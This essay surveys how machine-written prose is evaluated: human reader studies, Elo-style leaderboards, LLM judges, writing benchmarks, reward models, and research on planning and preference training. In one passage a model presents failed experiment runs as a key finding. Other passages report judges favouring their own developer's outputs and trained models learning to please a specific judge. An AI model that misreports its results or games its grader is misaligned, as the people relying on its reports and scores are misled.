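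Asking readers a narrower question usually raises agreement between them, but it can leave out what matters. Almost any two readers will agree on whether the boiler report gives a price, but they may well disagree on whether it makes a convincing case, which is what the committee needs to know. High agreement also doesn't prove good judgement, since two hurried readers may both be impressed by the same bold headings.

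### Experts and ordinary readers

The same three researchers had earlier helped develop the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts a test of creative thinking from the 1960s. In *Art or Artifice?*, published in 2024, ten experienced writers applied its 14 yes-or-no questions to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by models. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many questions as the professionals' stories. Those models are long out of date, so the size of the gap is now of historical interest.

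Ordinary readers can judge very differently. In another experiment published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh showed people poems by ChatGPT and by well-known poets such as Chaucer and Sylvia Plath. The participants, most of whom were not experts, did slightly worse than chance at telling the human poems from the machine ones. They also tended to rate ChatGPT's poems higher, including for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that people mistook the more difficult human poems for nonsense written by a machine.

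*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared the judgments of experts and ordinary readers in blind tests. Experts strongly preferred human writing to text from models that had only been prompted, while ordinary readers were divided.

The time readers spend on a text may matter as much as their training. Surge AI criticises LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, because users often spend only a few seconds on a vote. This favours confident prose and polished formatting over coherence. Surge AI has seen stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Even a professional might miss this in a hurry, while an amateur with half an hour might catch it. To separate the effects of training and time, researchers would need to rush some experts and give some ordinary readers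 unlimited time.

Experts have also read far more, so more phrases strike them as clichés. Regular users of a chatbot will probably come to see the phrases it uses most as clichés too.

Expert standards don't suit every kind of text. The editing study's category of unnecessary exposition is based on "show, don't tell", which is good advice for fiction, but a fire notice should state the obvious. A novelist's opinion of the boiler report would be useful, but it would be more useful to test whether committee members can say what the report recommends and why after reading it.

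### Blind and labelled texts

People who dislike machine prose tend to notice the bad examples. When a model writes well, they may assume that a person wrote the text. They may also blame a machine for a person's bad writing. Everyday experience can therefore confirm a low opinion of machine prose whether or not that opinion is fair, which is why blind tests are valuable.

Porter and Machery also told some participants that a person had written the poems, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing about the author. People who believed that an AI had written the poems gave them lower ratings, even when the real author was a famous poet.

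Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found a different pattern in a 2023 study of advertisements and campaign messages written by GPT-4 and by professionals. Readers who knew that a professional had written a text rated it more highly than readers who didn't know. Knowing that an AI had written a text made no clear difference to its rating. Both experiments used short texts and early models, and neither can show how readers would respond to a label on a forty-page report.

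Readers can have reasons other than prejudice for rating a text lower when it is labelled as machine-written. Wedding guests want the best man to have written his own speech, and a reader who knows that chatbots invent facts has good reason to be more sceptical of a medical leaflet written by one. Blind ratings are better for judging the words themselves, while labelled ratings show how people are likely to receive the text in real life, where they often know or suspect its origin.

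In the first round of the editing study, the writers knew that a machine had written every paragraph, which may have encouraged them to look for faults. The later rankings were blind, so knowledge of the source can't easily explain why the edited versions won. But a reader who has learned the model's habits may still recognize its writing without being told. For example, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs.

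### Evaluations of newer models

For Surge AI's Hemingway-bench ranking, screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy-editors made more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons of answers from different models. They also scored each answer overall and on eight qualities, such as coherence, humour and whether the model had grasped what the user really wanted. The requests included bedtime stories, emails to landlords and a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places, though all three now have successors.

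The judges' comments are more useful than the ranking because many address whether the writing suits its purpose. One user wanted a short speech thanking a child's school, to go with a gift of coffee. A model wrote, "May it warm your fingers the way your kindness warmed our hearts." The judge thought such lines might suit an awards ceremony but were too much for this occasion.

Another user asked for a story about moving from high school to college. The losing answer had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, when the main character had a law degree and an ex-wife. An editor could cut some of the metaphors in a few minutes, but the story would still be about the wrong part of the character's life.

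An automatic grader from a ranking called EQ-Bench had preferred that answer. Surge AI reports that this grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss if every comparison has a winner. That figure is the lowest, not an average, and the company chose the examples. Surge AI also sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic graders and quick public votes are unreliable. It describes one unanimous verdict but doesn't report how often the judges agreed overall.

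Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, instead tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports, graphics and experiment designs. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt per task. A score of 100% on the rubric would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task to a model.

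In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They may have met the easier criteria, so this doesn't mean that they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. The rubrics covered much more than writing, so the scores are not marks for prose, but some failures were in choosing and presenting what mattered.

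The strongest models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that the models were weaker at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

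The first mistake shows a limit of most of the methods above. A reader who saw only the finished report might find the false discovery clear, well placed and interesting, and prefer that report in a blind comparison. The reader would have to know how the experiment had gone to see that the discovery was the wrong thing to report. Judging structure in non-fiction therefore often takes knowledge of the subject as well as skill in judging prose.

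Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

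## How writing is scored automatically

A developer who wants to compare twenty models on a thousand tasks has 20,000 texts to score. Careful human readers are too slow and expensive for that, so most large comparisons use a language model as the judge.

### How a judge scores one text

Suppose a model has written a report for councillors on whether the library should open on Sundays. A program sends the judge a prompt containing the original request, the report, a rubric, and instructions to score the report from 1 to 10 on each criterion and briefly justify each score. The judge writes its scores one token at a time, like any other text. If the program picks tokens with some randomness, the same report may get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

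The report might get 8 for its recommendation, 9 for its use of the figures, 7 for its answers to objections, 8 for tone and 10 for keeping to 500 words. The program averages these to 8.4. A report that got 2 for its recommendation and 10 for everything else would also average 8.4, though it would be of little use to the councillors. A report that made the same point in three paragraphs might lose no marks, because no criterion covers repetition.

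Running the judge several times and averaging the results reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent mistake. Judges may also give nearly everything a 7 or an 8. *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, part of the public EQ-Bench tests, uses the spread of a judge's scores as a rough sign of whether the judge can tell strong models from weak ones. It also notes that comparing two texts is easier for judges than scoring one.

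### How wins become ratings

To turn thousands of pairwise comparisons into a ranking, most leaderboards use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength *s* and predicts:

P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A should win three comparisons in four. Software looks for the set of strengths that makes the observed results most probable.

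Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means that one competitor is ten times as strong as the other. With ratings R_A and R_B, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 ÷ 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of comparisons. A should win about 76% with a 200-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead.

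The formula can also predict results between models that have not been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings will fit the results.

Elo's original method updates the ratings after every game. With a typical step size of 32, a player with a 64% chance of winning gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat. The final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the games. A Bradley-Terry calculation can avoid this by using all the results at once.

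Either kind of rating shows only how a model compares with the others in the ranking, so two models 100 points apart could both write well or both write badly.

### What the benchmarks reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 writing requests in Chinese and English, some with thousands of words of source material. A single rubric would not suit both a legal opinion and an advertisement, so Claude 3.7 wrote five criteria for each request, and people reviewed them. A smaller model, which the researchers trained on about 155,000 of Claude's scores, rates each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the final score is the average. This method agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two methods with fixed criteria.

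Many of the marks are for following instructions. About half of the requests specify a format and 442 specify a style, and models tend to do well on the criteria that check these. GPT-4o averaged 8.0 on the style criteria but 6.8 overall. A response is marked on whether its points are in a sensible order only if Claude happened to write a criterion about this for that request.

Wu and colleagues also used their judge to select training examples. DeepSeek-R1 answered 24,000 new requests, and they kept the half that the judge scored higher. Training on those 12,000 answers raised the benchmark score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 5.6 to 7.4, above GPT-4o's score. However, the same judge scored both the training examples and the benchmark results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 7.7, so training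 on its answers, even without the judge's selection, could also explain much of the gain.

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made structure a larger part of the score. Its 1,302 Chinese tasks cover 12 genres, including fiction, speeches and contracts. Models fill gaps in an existing text, expand an outline, or write from a one-sentence summary.

The scoring method has three branches: content (coherence, logic, richness, and the opening and ending), format (plot and structure, paragraphing, and headings), and overall impression. For each task, a model sets the weights within the content and format branches, and a program then does the arithmetic. When a judge instead produced its own criteria and gave all its scores in a single answer, the weights varied more than three times as much from run to run.

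To test the method, 36 expert annotators scored texts by nine models on 221 of the tasks. The models' average human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.93. This figure comes from only nine pairs of averages, so it shows that the method can rank models but not that it can mark a single text accurately. A plain rubric reached 0.89 at less than a fifth of the cost. BLEU-1, which essentially counts the words a text shares with a reference answer, usually one written by a person, reached 0.75. A measure that ignores word order and meaning can thus correlate fairly well with human scores when both are averaged over hundreds of texts.

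Feng and colleagues learned more about structure by damaging 50 texts. They deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences, repeated up to three paragraphs elsewhere, or converted the text to the wrong genre.

| Damage | Change in score, three-branch method | Change in score, judge that planned its own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Missing passages | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Repeated paragraphs | −0.49 | −0.30 |
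| Converted to a poem | −0.62 | +0.82 |
| Converted to an official document | −0.97 | +0.20 |

The three-branch method lowered its scores for every kind of damage, though by only half a point out of ten when whole paragraphs were repeated. The other judge rated the poems above the texts the tasks had asked for. The researchers did not shuffle any paragraphs, which would have been the most direct test of whether the three-branch method responds to bad order.

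Lech Mazur's story benchmark is narrower. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven model graders scored each story on 16 questions, six about general qualities such as plot structure and cohesion, and ten about how well the story used each element. A model could therefore earn many of the marks by including all the assigned elements, and a story this short leaves little room for structural problems.

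The benchmark has since switched to pairwise comparisons. Epoch AI stopped updating its page on the benchmark because the new ratings depend on which models are in the ranking, so a model's rating can change even if its stories do not. In one 2026 version of the new ranking, GPT-5.4 came first of 23 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifteenth. Hemingway-bench's human judges had put two Gemini 3 models in their top three. The two rankings covered different models and tasks, so they don't strictly conflict, but a buyer could get a very different idea of Gemini's writing depending on which one they saw.

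EQ-Bench's creative writing test has 32 prompts, which each model attempts three times. The prompts target known weaknesses, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where people are in a room. A Claude model scores each piece against a rubric, then compares it with pieces by models of similar rank and records the winner's margin on each criterion. The criteria include originality, atmosphere, avoiding clichés, coherence and following instructions. The test measures much more than whether a model follows instructions, but most of the criteria concern prose style or characters, and hardly any concern the order of events.

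EQ-Bench also has a leaderboard for long-form writing. A long story has far more places where its structure can fail. To detect these failures, a judge needs to read the whole text and answer questions about the order of its parts and the emphasis each one gets. A judge that scored each chapter separately could miss that a scene occurs twice.

### Judges trained on people's choices

Developers can also train a judge on examples of what people preferred, without writing a rubric. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduces a test for such judges, along with a set of judges evaluated on it. The test, called the Writing Quality Benchmark, contains 4,729 judgements from five datasets. Each item is a pair of texts, and the judge has to pick the one marked as better. Guessing would score about 50%.

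The researchers trained their reward models on 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, each a machine-written original and a professional's edit of it. The best was a small model trained both to score a paragraph from 1 to 10 and to pick the better of two. The AI detector in the table is Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

| Texts compared | Pairs | Trained judge | o3 | GPT-4o | AI detector |
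|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine texts (Synthetic Mirror) | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Machine paragraphs and edited versions (LAMP) | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Stories by people and models (Art or Artifice) | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of human texts (Style Mimic) | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Machine texts with public votes (LM Arena) | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
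| Average of the five datasets | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o did worse than chance overall because it chose the machine text in more than nine out of ten pairs in the first dataset. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised its average to 54.3%, but adding more did not help.

The trained judge's ten-point lead over o3 is less impressive than it looks because it comes entirely from the first two datasets. The detector got every pair right in the first dataset, so a judge could succeed there by recognising machine prose without identifying what made one text better. The second dataset came from the same editing project as the judge's training examples. On the other three, o3 did as well or better without special training.

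Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether the trained judge could help a model revise. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, trained on the professional edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft. The judge scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, working without a rubric, ranked the original draft, the top-scoring revision and another revision picked at random, with three writers ranking each set.

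The top-scoring revisions had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for random revisions and 2.26 for the drafts, where lower is better. Random revisions were only slightly better than the drafts, so choosing among revisions evidently mattered more than revising itself. Individual writers agreed with the judge 80% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by more than three points, but only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less. A developer who reports a half-point gain on such a scale may therefore be reporting an improvement that readers can hardly notice.

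The researchers also used a version of the judge to examine how much the content of a request matters. Models received median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 when given requests of about 30 words, while the award-winning authors' own passages got 8.9. With detailed requests of 150 to 200 words, the best models reached about 7, while creative writing students working from the same details got 8.6. This fits the idea that prose is often vague because the writer has nothing definite to say. However, the researchers had trained this version to give 10 to paragraphs by five award-winning authors, so the high scores for similar authors aren't independent evidence of the quality of their writing.

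### Learning from Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of human choices, taken from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. The collection has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

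Votes also depend on things other than quality. An earlier story has more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was the later one. They required at least ten votes for each story and a clear gap between the two. In the remaining pairs, the longer story had won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

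One type of judge used the Bradley-Terry formula directly. It gives each story a score, *r*, and training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

The function σ converts the difference in scores into the probability that the preferred story wins. If the preferred story scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the judge more. Another type of judge wrote "A" or "B" instead of giving scores.

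| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best trained judges, either type | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Trained judge that wrote out its reasoning first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

A trained judge scored five points higher than the best untrained one, but having a trained judge explain its choice first made it worse. Selecting the data carefully also mattered. A small judge trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times reached only 65%. Another, trained without the correction for length, reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

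Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. Some losing stories were confusing, but they were not typically incoherent. A judge trained on these votes therefore learns what entertains readers of very short stories (550 words on average), but learns little about recognising a badly organised report.

The judge also did poorly on other kinds of text. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, it scored 66.8% on the pairs of human texts but between 47% and 54% on the other four datasets, including 47.2% on the stories in Art or Artifice.

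The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for 64 new stories on each of 40 prompts and used the judge to select the best and worst for each prompt. People who compared the two chose the one the judge had rated best only 56.4% of the time, a lead of about 45 points on the Elo scale. Training a model to raise such a score might therefore improve its writing very little for readers.

### Length, polish and a judge's own style

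Judges often favour longer answers. This is sometimes justified, because a longer answer may explain more. But Feng and colleagues found that longer texts scored slightly lower when models expanded an outline or wrote from a summary, and higher when models filled gaps.

LMSYS (2024), the group that started the voting site LMArena, corrected its ranking of models for length and formatting by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. If answers with more headings tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the calculation attributes part of those wins to the headings and removes it from the models' ratings. LMArena's votes come from people, but the same correction works for a model judge. It can overcorrect, however, because it discounts headings that helped the reader find something as much as headings that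 only made the answer look thorough.

Automated judges may also reward polish that doesn't suit the request. Surge AI describes an angry mother who asked for a text message to her partner. A human expert preferred the answer that gave her sound advice and a clear, firm message. EQ-Bench's judge preferred an answer that, in Surge AI's view, belonged in an FAQ, and praised its organisation, transitions and varied sentences. Those are good qualities in a report, but not what this request needed. The answer also contradicted the request by promising the partner time with the children, even though they were going to be left with him.

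A human judge had found the college story too full of metaphors, and EQ-Bench's judge also marked it down for being too poetic. But EQ-Bench's judge preferred the story for originality, coherence, avoiding clichés and several other criteria, which outweighed the penalty. Adding a criterion against a fault therefore doesn't ensure that the fault will lower the final score.

Some judges also favour their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared the scores of nine model judges with expert annotations on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently gave higher scores to their own answers and to answers by other models from the same developer. These judges would score a rival developer's model lower even if readers liked its answers just as much.

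Such favouritism is hard to measure because a strong model may deserve high marks from itself. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that existing measures confuse bias with writing ability. They also apply the term "self-preference bias" to judges that are too harsh on their own work. A fair test compares the judge's scores with an independent standard. If experts think two reports are equally good, but the judge gives its own report an 8 and the other a 6, the difference is probably due to bias.

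Chakrabarty and colleagues report that a model compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with its own version of the same scene. Ernaux describes a dinner at a restaurant in Tours and the resentment of being treated with contempt. In the model's version, the narrator realises that this was "not just a meal but the precise moment when social class became visible". The model preferred its own version and praised its emotional depth. That version uses a stock construction and explains its theme to the reader, two habits that the professional editors spent much of their time removing.

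### Which damage lowers the score

One way to find out what a judge responds to is to damage a text in a particular way and see how far its score falls. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 score short passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, then altered each passage by hand in six ways and had the model score the results. A second model, QwQ, did the same scoring in a single run.

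| Change to the passage | Average points lost, DeepSeek-R1 | Average points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Images and sensory details removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Varied rhythm made uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Author's voice made neutral | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure simplified and broken up | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, damaging the sentences lowered scores by almost seven times as many points as simplifying the words. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" in the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, for instance, made little difference. Yet the model's explanations of its scores often cited precise vocabulary as a strength. A judge's explanation is thus a poor guide to what changes its score, and developers can find out more reliably by altering the text and scoring it again.

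The most damaging single change, which Moëll calls "structure", altered the complexity of sentences. The experiment did not move any paragraphs or bury a main point, so it can't show whether the judge responds to how a document is organised. The changes also differed in size, since replacing a few words alters a passage much less than breaking up all its sentences.

Some texts may also have scored higher because they were famous. In a related test of 30 texts, DeepSeek-R1 named the author or the work in its reasoning for six of them, all in the top two quality categories. Moëll wrote imitations of five literary passages to see whether unfamiliar text in the same style would score lower. The imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3, but the imitations were probably worse, which could also explain the gap.

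No human readers scored the damaged passages. Many readers would also dislike Fitzgerald's prose broken into fragments, so the judge's large penalty may be reasonable. It would be a problem if the same judge penalised a council report for being split into short, plain sentences, but an experiment on famous novelists can't show whether it would. A useful next test would give judges overpacked sentences alongside plain rewrites.

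### Whether a biased judge can still rank models

Defenders of automatic scoring can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a leaderboard can rank models correctly despite errors on individual texts. Suppose model A writes the better answer on 70% of tasks, and the judge picks the better answer only 60% of the time. A will win 54% of the comparisons: 42% where it was better and the judge was right, and 12% where it was worse and the judge was wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, A would have a more than 99% chance of coming out ahead, though its measured lead would be 28 Elo points instead of 147.

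This is a strong argument, and the correlation of 0.93 in *HoWToBench* supports it. A bias that affects all models equally also does little harm. If every text gains half a point for good grammar, the ranking stays the same.

The argument fails when the bias favours one model over another. Suppose the same judge's bias towards model B's style gives B one in ten of the comparisons that A would otherwise have won. A's share falls from 54% to 48.6%, and B takes the lead. Adding tasks then makes the wrong result more certain. A bias towards the judge's own family of models has this effect, as does a bias towards metaphors if one model uses far more of them. Surge AI reports that many leading developers have found that EQ-Bench scores correlate negatively with good creative writing, but it does not name the developers or give their figures.

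Using judges from several developers reduces favouritism, because the ranking no longer depends on a single family of models. Swapping the order of the two texts, as Fein and colleagues did with their untrained judges, cancels a preference for whichever comes first. Neither precaution removes a preference that all the judges share, and they may share some, because models from different developers use many of the same stock phrases and story structures. Human readers then need to check the ranking on a sample of the texts, especially when two models write in noticeably different styles.

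An accurate ranking is also of limited use to an editor assessing a single report. The judge in the example would still be wrong about two pairs in every five, and the editor could not tell from its results on a thousand other tasks whether it was wrong about this report.

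## What next-word prediction and human ratings do to prose

Explanations of machine prose usually start from one of two facts about training. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and many people think this is why they can't organise a document. Most assistants then learn from people's preferences, which could explain why so much of their writing sounds alike.

### The argument from next-word prediction

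The popular argument goes like this:

1. A language model chooses one word at a time.
2. A well-structured text needs a plan, which the writer makes before choosing the words.
3. A language model therefore can't write a well-structured text.

People type one word at a time and can still plan, so writing this way doesn't rule out planning. A language model would be unable to plan only if it couldn't take account of later words when choosing the next one.

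There is a mathematical objection too. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

A good enough next-word predictor could structure a text, but this doesn't show that training produces one. Suppose that 90% of people who open a report to councillors with a recommendation turn next to the cost. After a recommendation, a perfect predictor would give continuations about cost a total probability of 90%. It would match people in the same way at every later word, so its reports would show the same range of structures as human reports, including the bad ones. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes this argument as the most tempting defence of next-word prediction.

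A passage of prose can continue in many good ways, and an odd word in the second paragraph need not spoil the fourth. The contradictions that Li and colleagues found in long stories did not lead to more and more errors either. Critics often reply that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong word at each step, the chance of at least one wrong word in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But this calculation assumes only one right answer.

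Bachmann and Nagarajan think the more serious problem arises during training. At each step the model is given the correct text so far, even if it would have produced different words. They designed a puzzle like a road map, in which several roads lead out of a central town but only one reaches the destination. The model has to list the towns along that road. The only hard step is choosing the first town after the centre, because from there each town has just one road onward.

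Training always gave the models the correct first town before they had to predict the next, so they learned to follow a road without learning how to choose one. They failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. Models trained to predict several words at once solved the puzzle in some settings.

Reports resemble this puzzle in that the opening sentence depends on the conclusion, while many later words follow easily from the ones just before them. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models learning to write stories might have the same problem, but they tested models only on the puzzle.

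### How far ahead models look

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the word that has to rhyme comes last. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model can write the second line. It can improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it can plan, choosing the rhyme in advance and writing a line that leads to it.

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers tracked features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit"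 feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models never look ahead. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some features.

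Later studies of open models disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal state at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new rhyme changed the middle of the line as well as the end. The researchers conclude that even the smallest models plan.

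Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test, in which a planned word must cause the model to write a lead-up that suits it. The largest of their five main Qwen-3 models, with 14 billion parameters, met this test over very short distances. For example, it wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant". In couplets, steering the model often changed the rhyme, but the new lead-up made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lead-up did. Apart from short phrases such as "in the night", they found little planning several words ahead.

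Both studies report that information about the rhyme is present early, but they differ on how well the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines the presence of information separately from its use. Researchers may be able to read a future word from a model's internal state, but to show that the model uses this information, they have to change that state and see a different result.

A couplet is also much shorter than a report. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict whole paragraphs from the internal state of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at the paragraph break just before them. Its two methods produced paragraphs with average similarities to the real ones of 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.20 for unrelated text. When the model was given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph, the score was 0.50. The internal state therefore revealed about as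 much about the coming paragraph as its first few words would.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole text from the model's state just before it began to write. The recovered outline usually matched the general subject, but this is weak evidence of a plan because the prompt already reveals the subject. Only 24% of outlines shared even minimal details with the real one. A larger model, Gemma 2 9B, showed little sign of the next paragraph's topic until it reached the paragraph break. They call the model "relatively myopic", though they accept that it may have had plans their methods couldn't detect.

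### What remains of the argument

This evidence is compatible with the claim that next-word training does little to teach a model to plan a whole document, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that models can't structure a text. Most words in a report are fairly predictable from the sentence they are in, so knowing how the report will end improves the prediction of only a few of them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after exhausting easier ways to improve its predictions. They add that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices.

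Published writing also doesn't show how people planned it. Someone may write a report's opening last, after rearranging the sections, but the finished report that a model trains on shows only their final order. When the model writes a report, it has to settle on an opening before it has worked out the rest, unless it outlines first or revises afterwards.

The evidence on planning comes mostly from small models, and none of these studies tested whether a 2026 frontier model determines its conclusion before it starts generating a forty-page report.

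Next-word prediction also does not explain the noun-heavy style of chat assistants well, because base models show much less of it. The style must come mainly from post-training.

### How preference training narrows style

In preference training, developers adjust a model to earn high scores from a reward model. If the score were all that mattered, the model might find strange texts that score well and write little else. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training tries to maximise:

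average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a measure called KL divergence. It grows when the new model often writes things that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same in the new model. If one answer's reward is higher by β, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. A small β therefore lets small differences in reward have large effects.

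By this formula, equally good answers should stay as varied as they were. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't, because raters prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily read statements to be truer. In their account, a reward has two main parts:

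reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)

The starting model's probability is a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the raters' bias towards typical text. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If raters have any bias towards typical text, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to that power makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

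For example, suppose a model starts 60% of its letters to the council with "I am writing to ask" and 40% with "Please could you", and both openings are equally good. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, so each probability is cubed, giving 0.216 and 0.064. Dividing each by their total, 0.280, gives about 77% for the first opening and 23% for the second.

The effect is larger over a whole letter. If the letter involves ten independent choices like this one, the chance that the model picks the more common phrasing every time rises from 0.6% to about 7%. A council clerk who opens hundreds of these letters would see the same one repeatedly, though someone who read only one would notice nothing odd.

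Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

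These estimates can't go straight into the formula for γ, because they use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more typical and more useful, so the raters may have been partly rewarding clarity.

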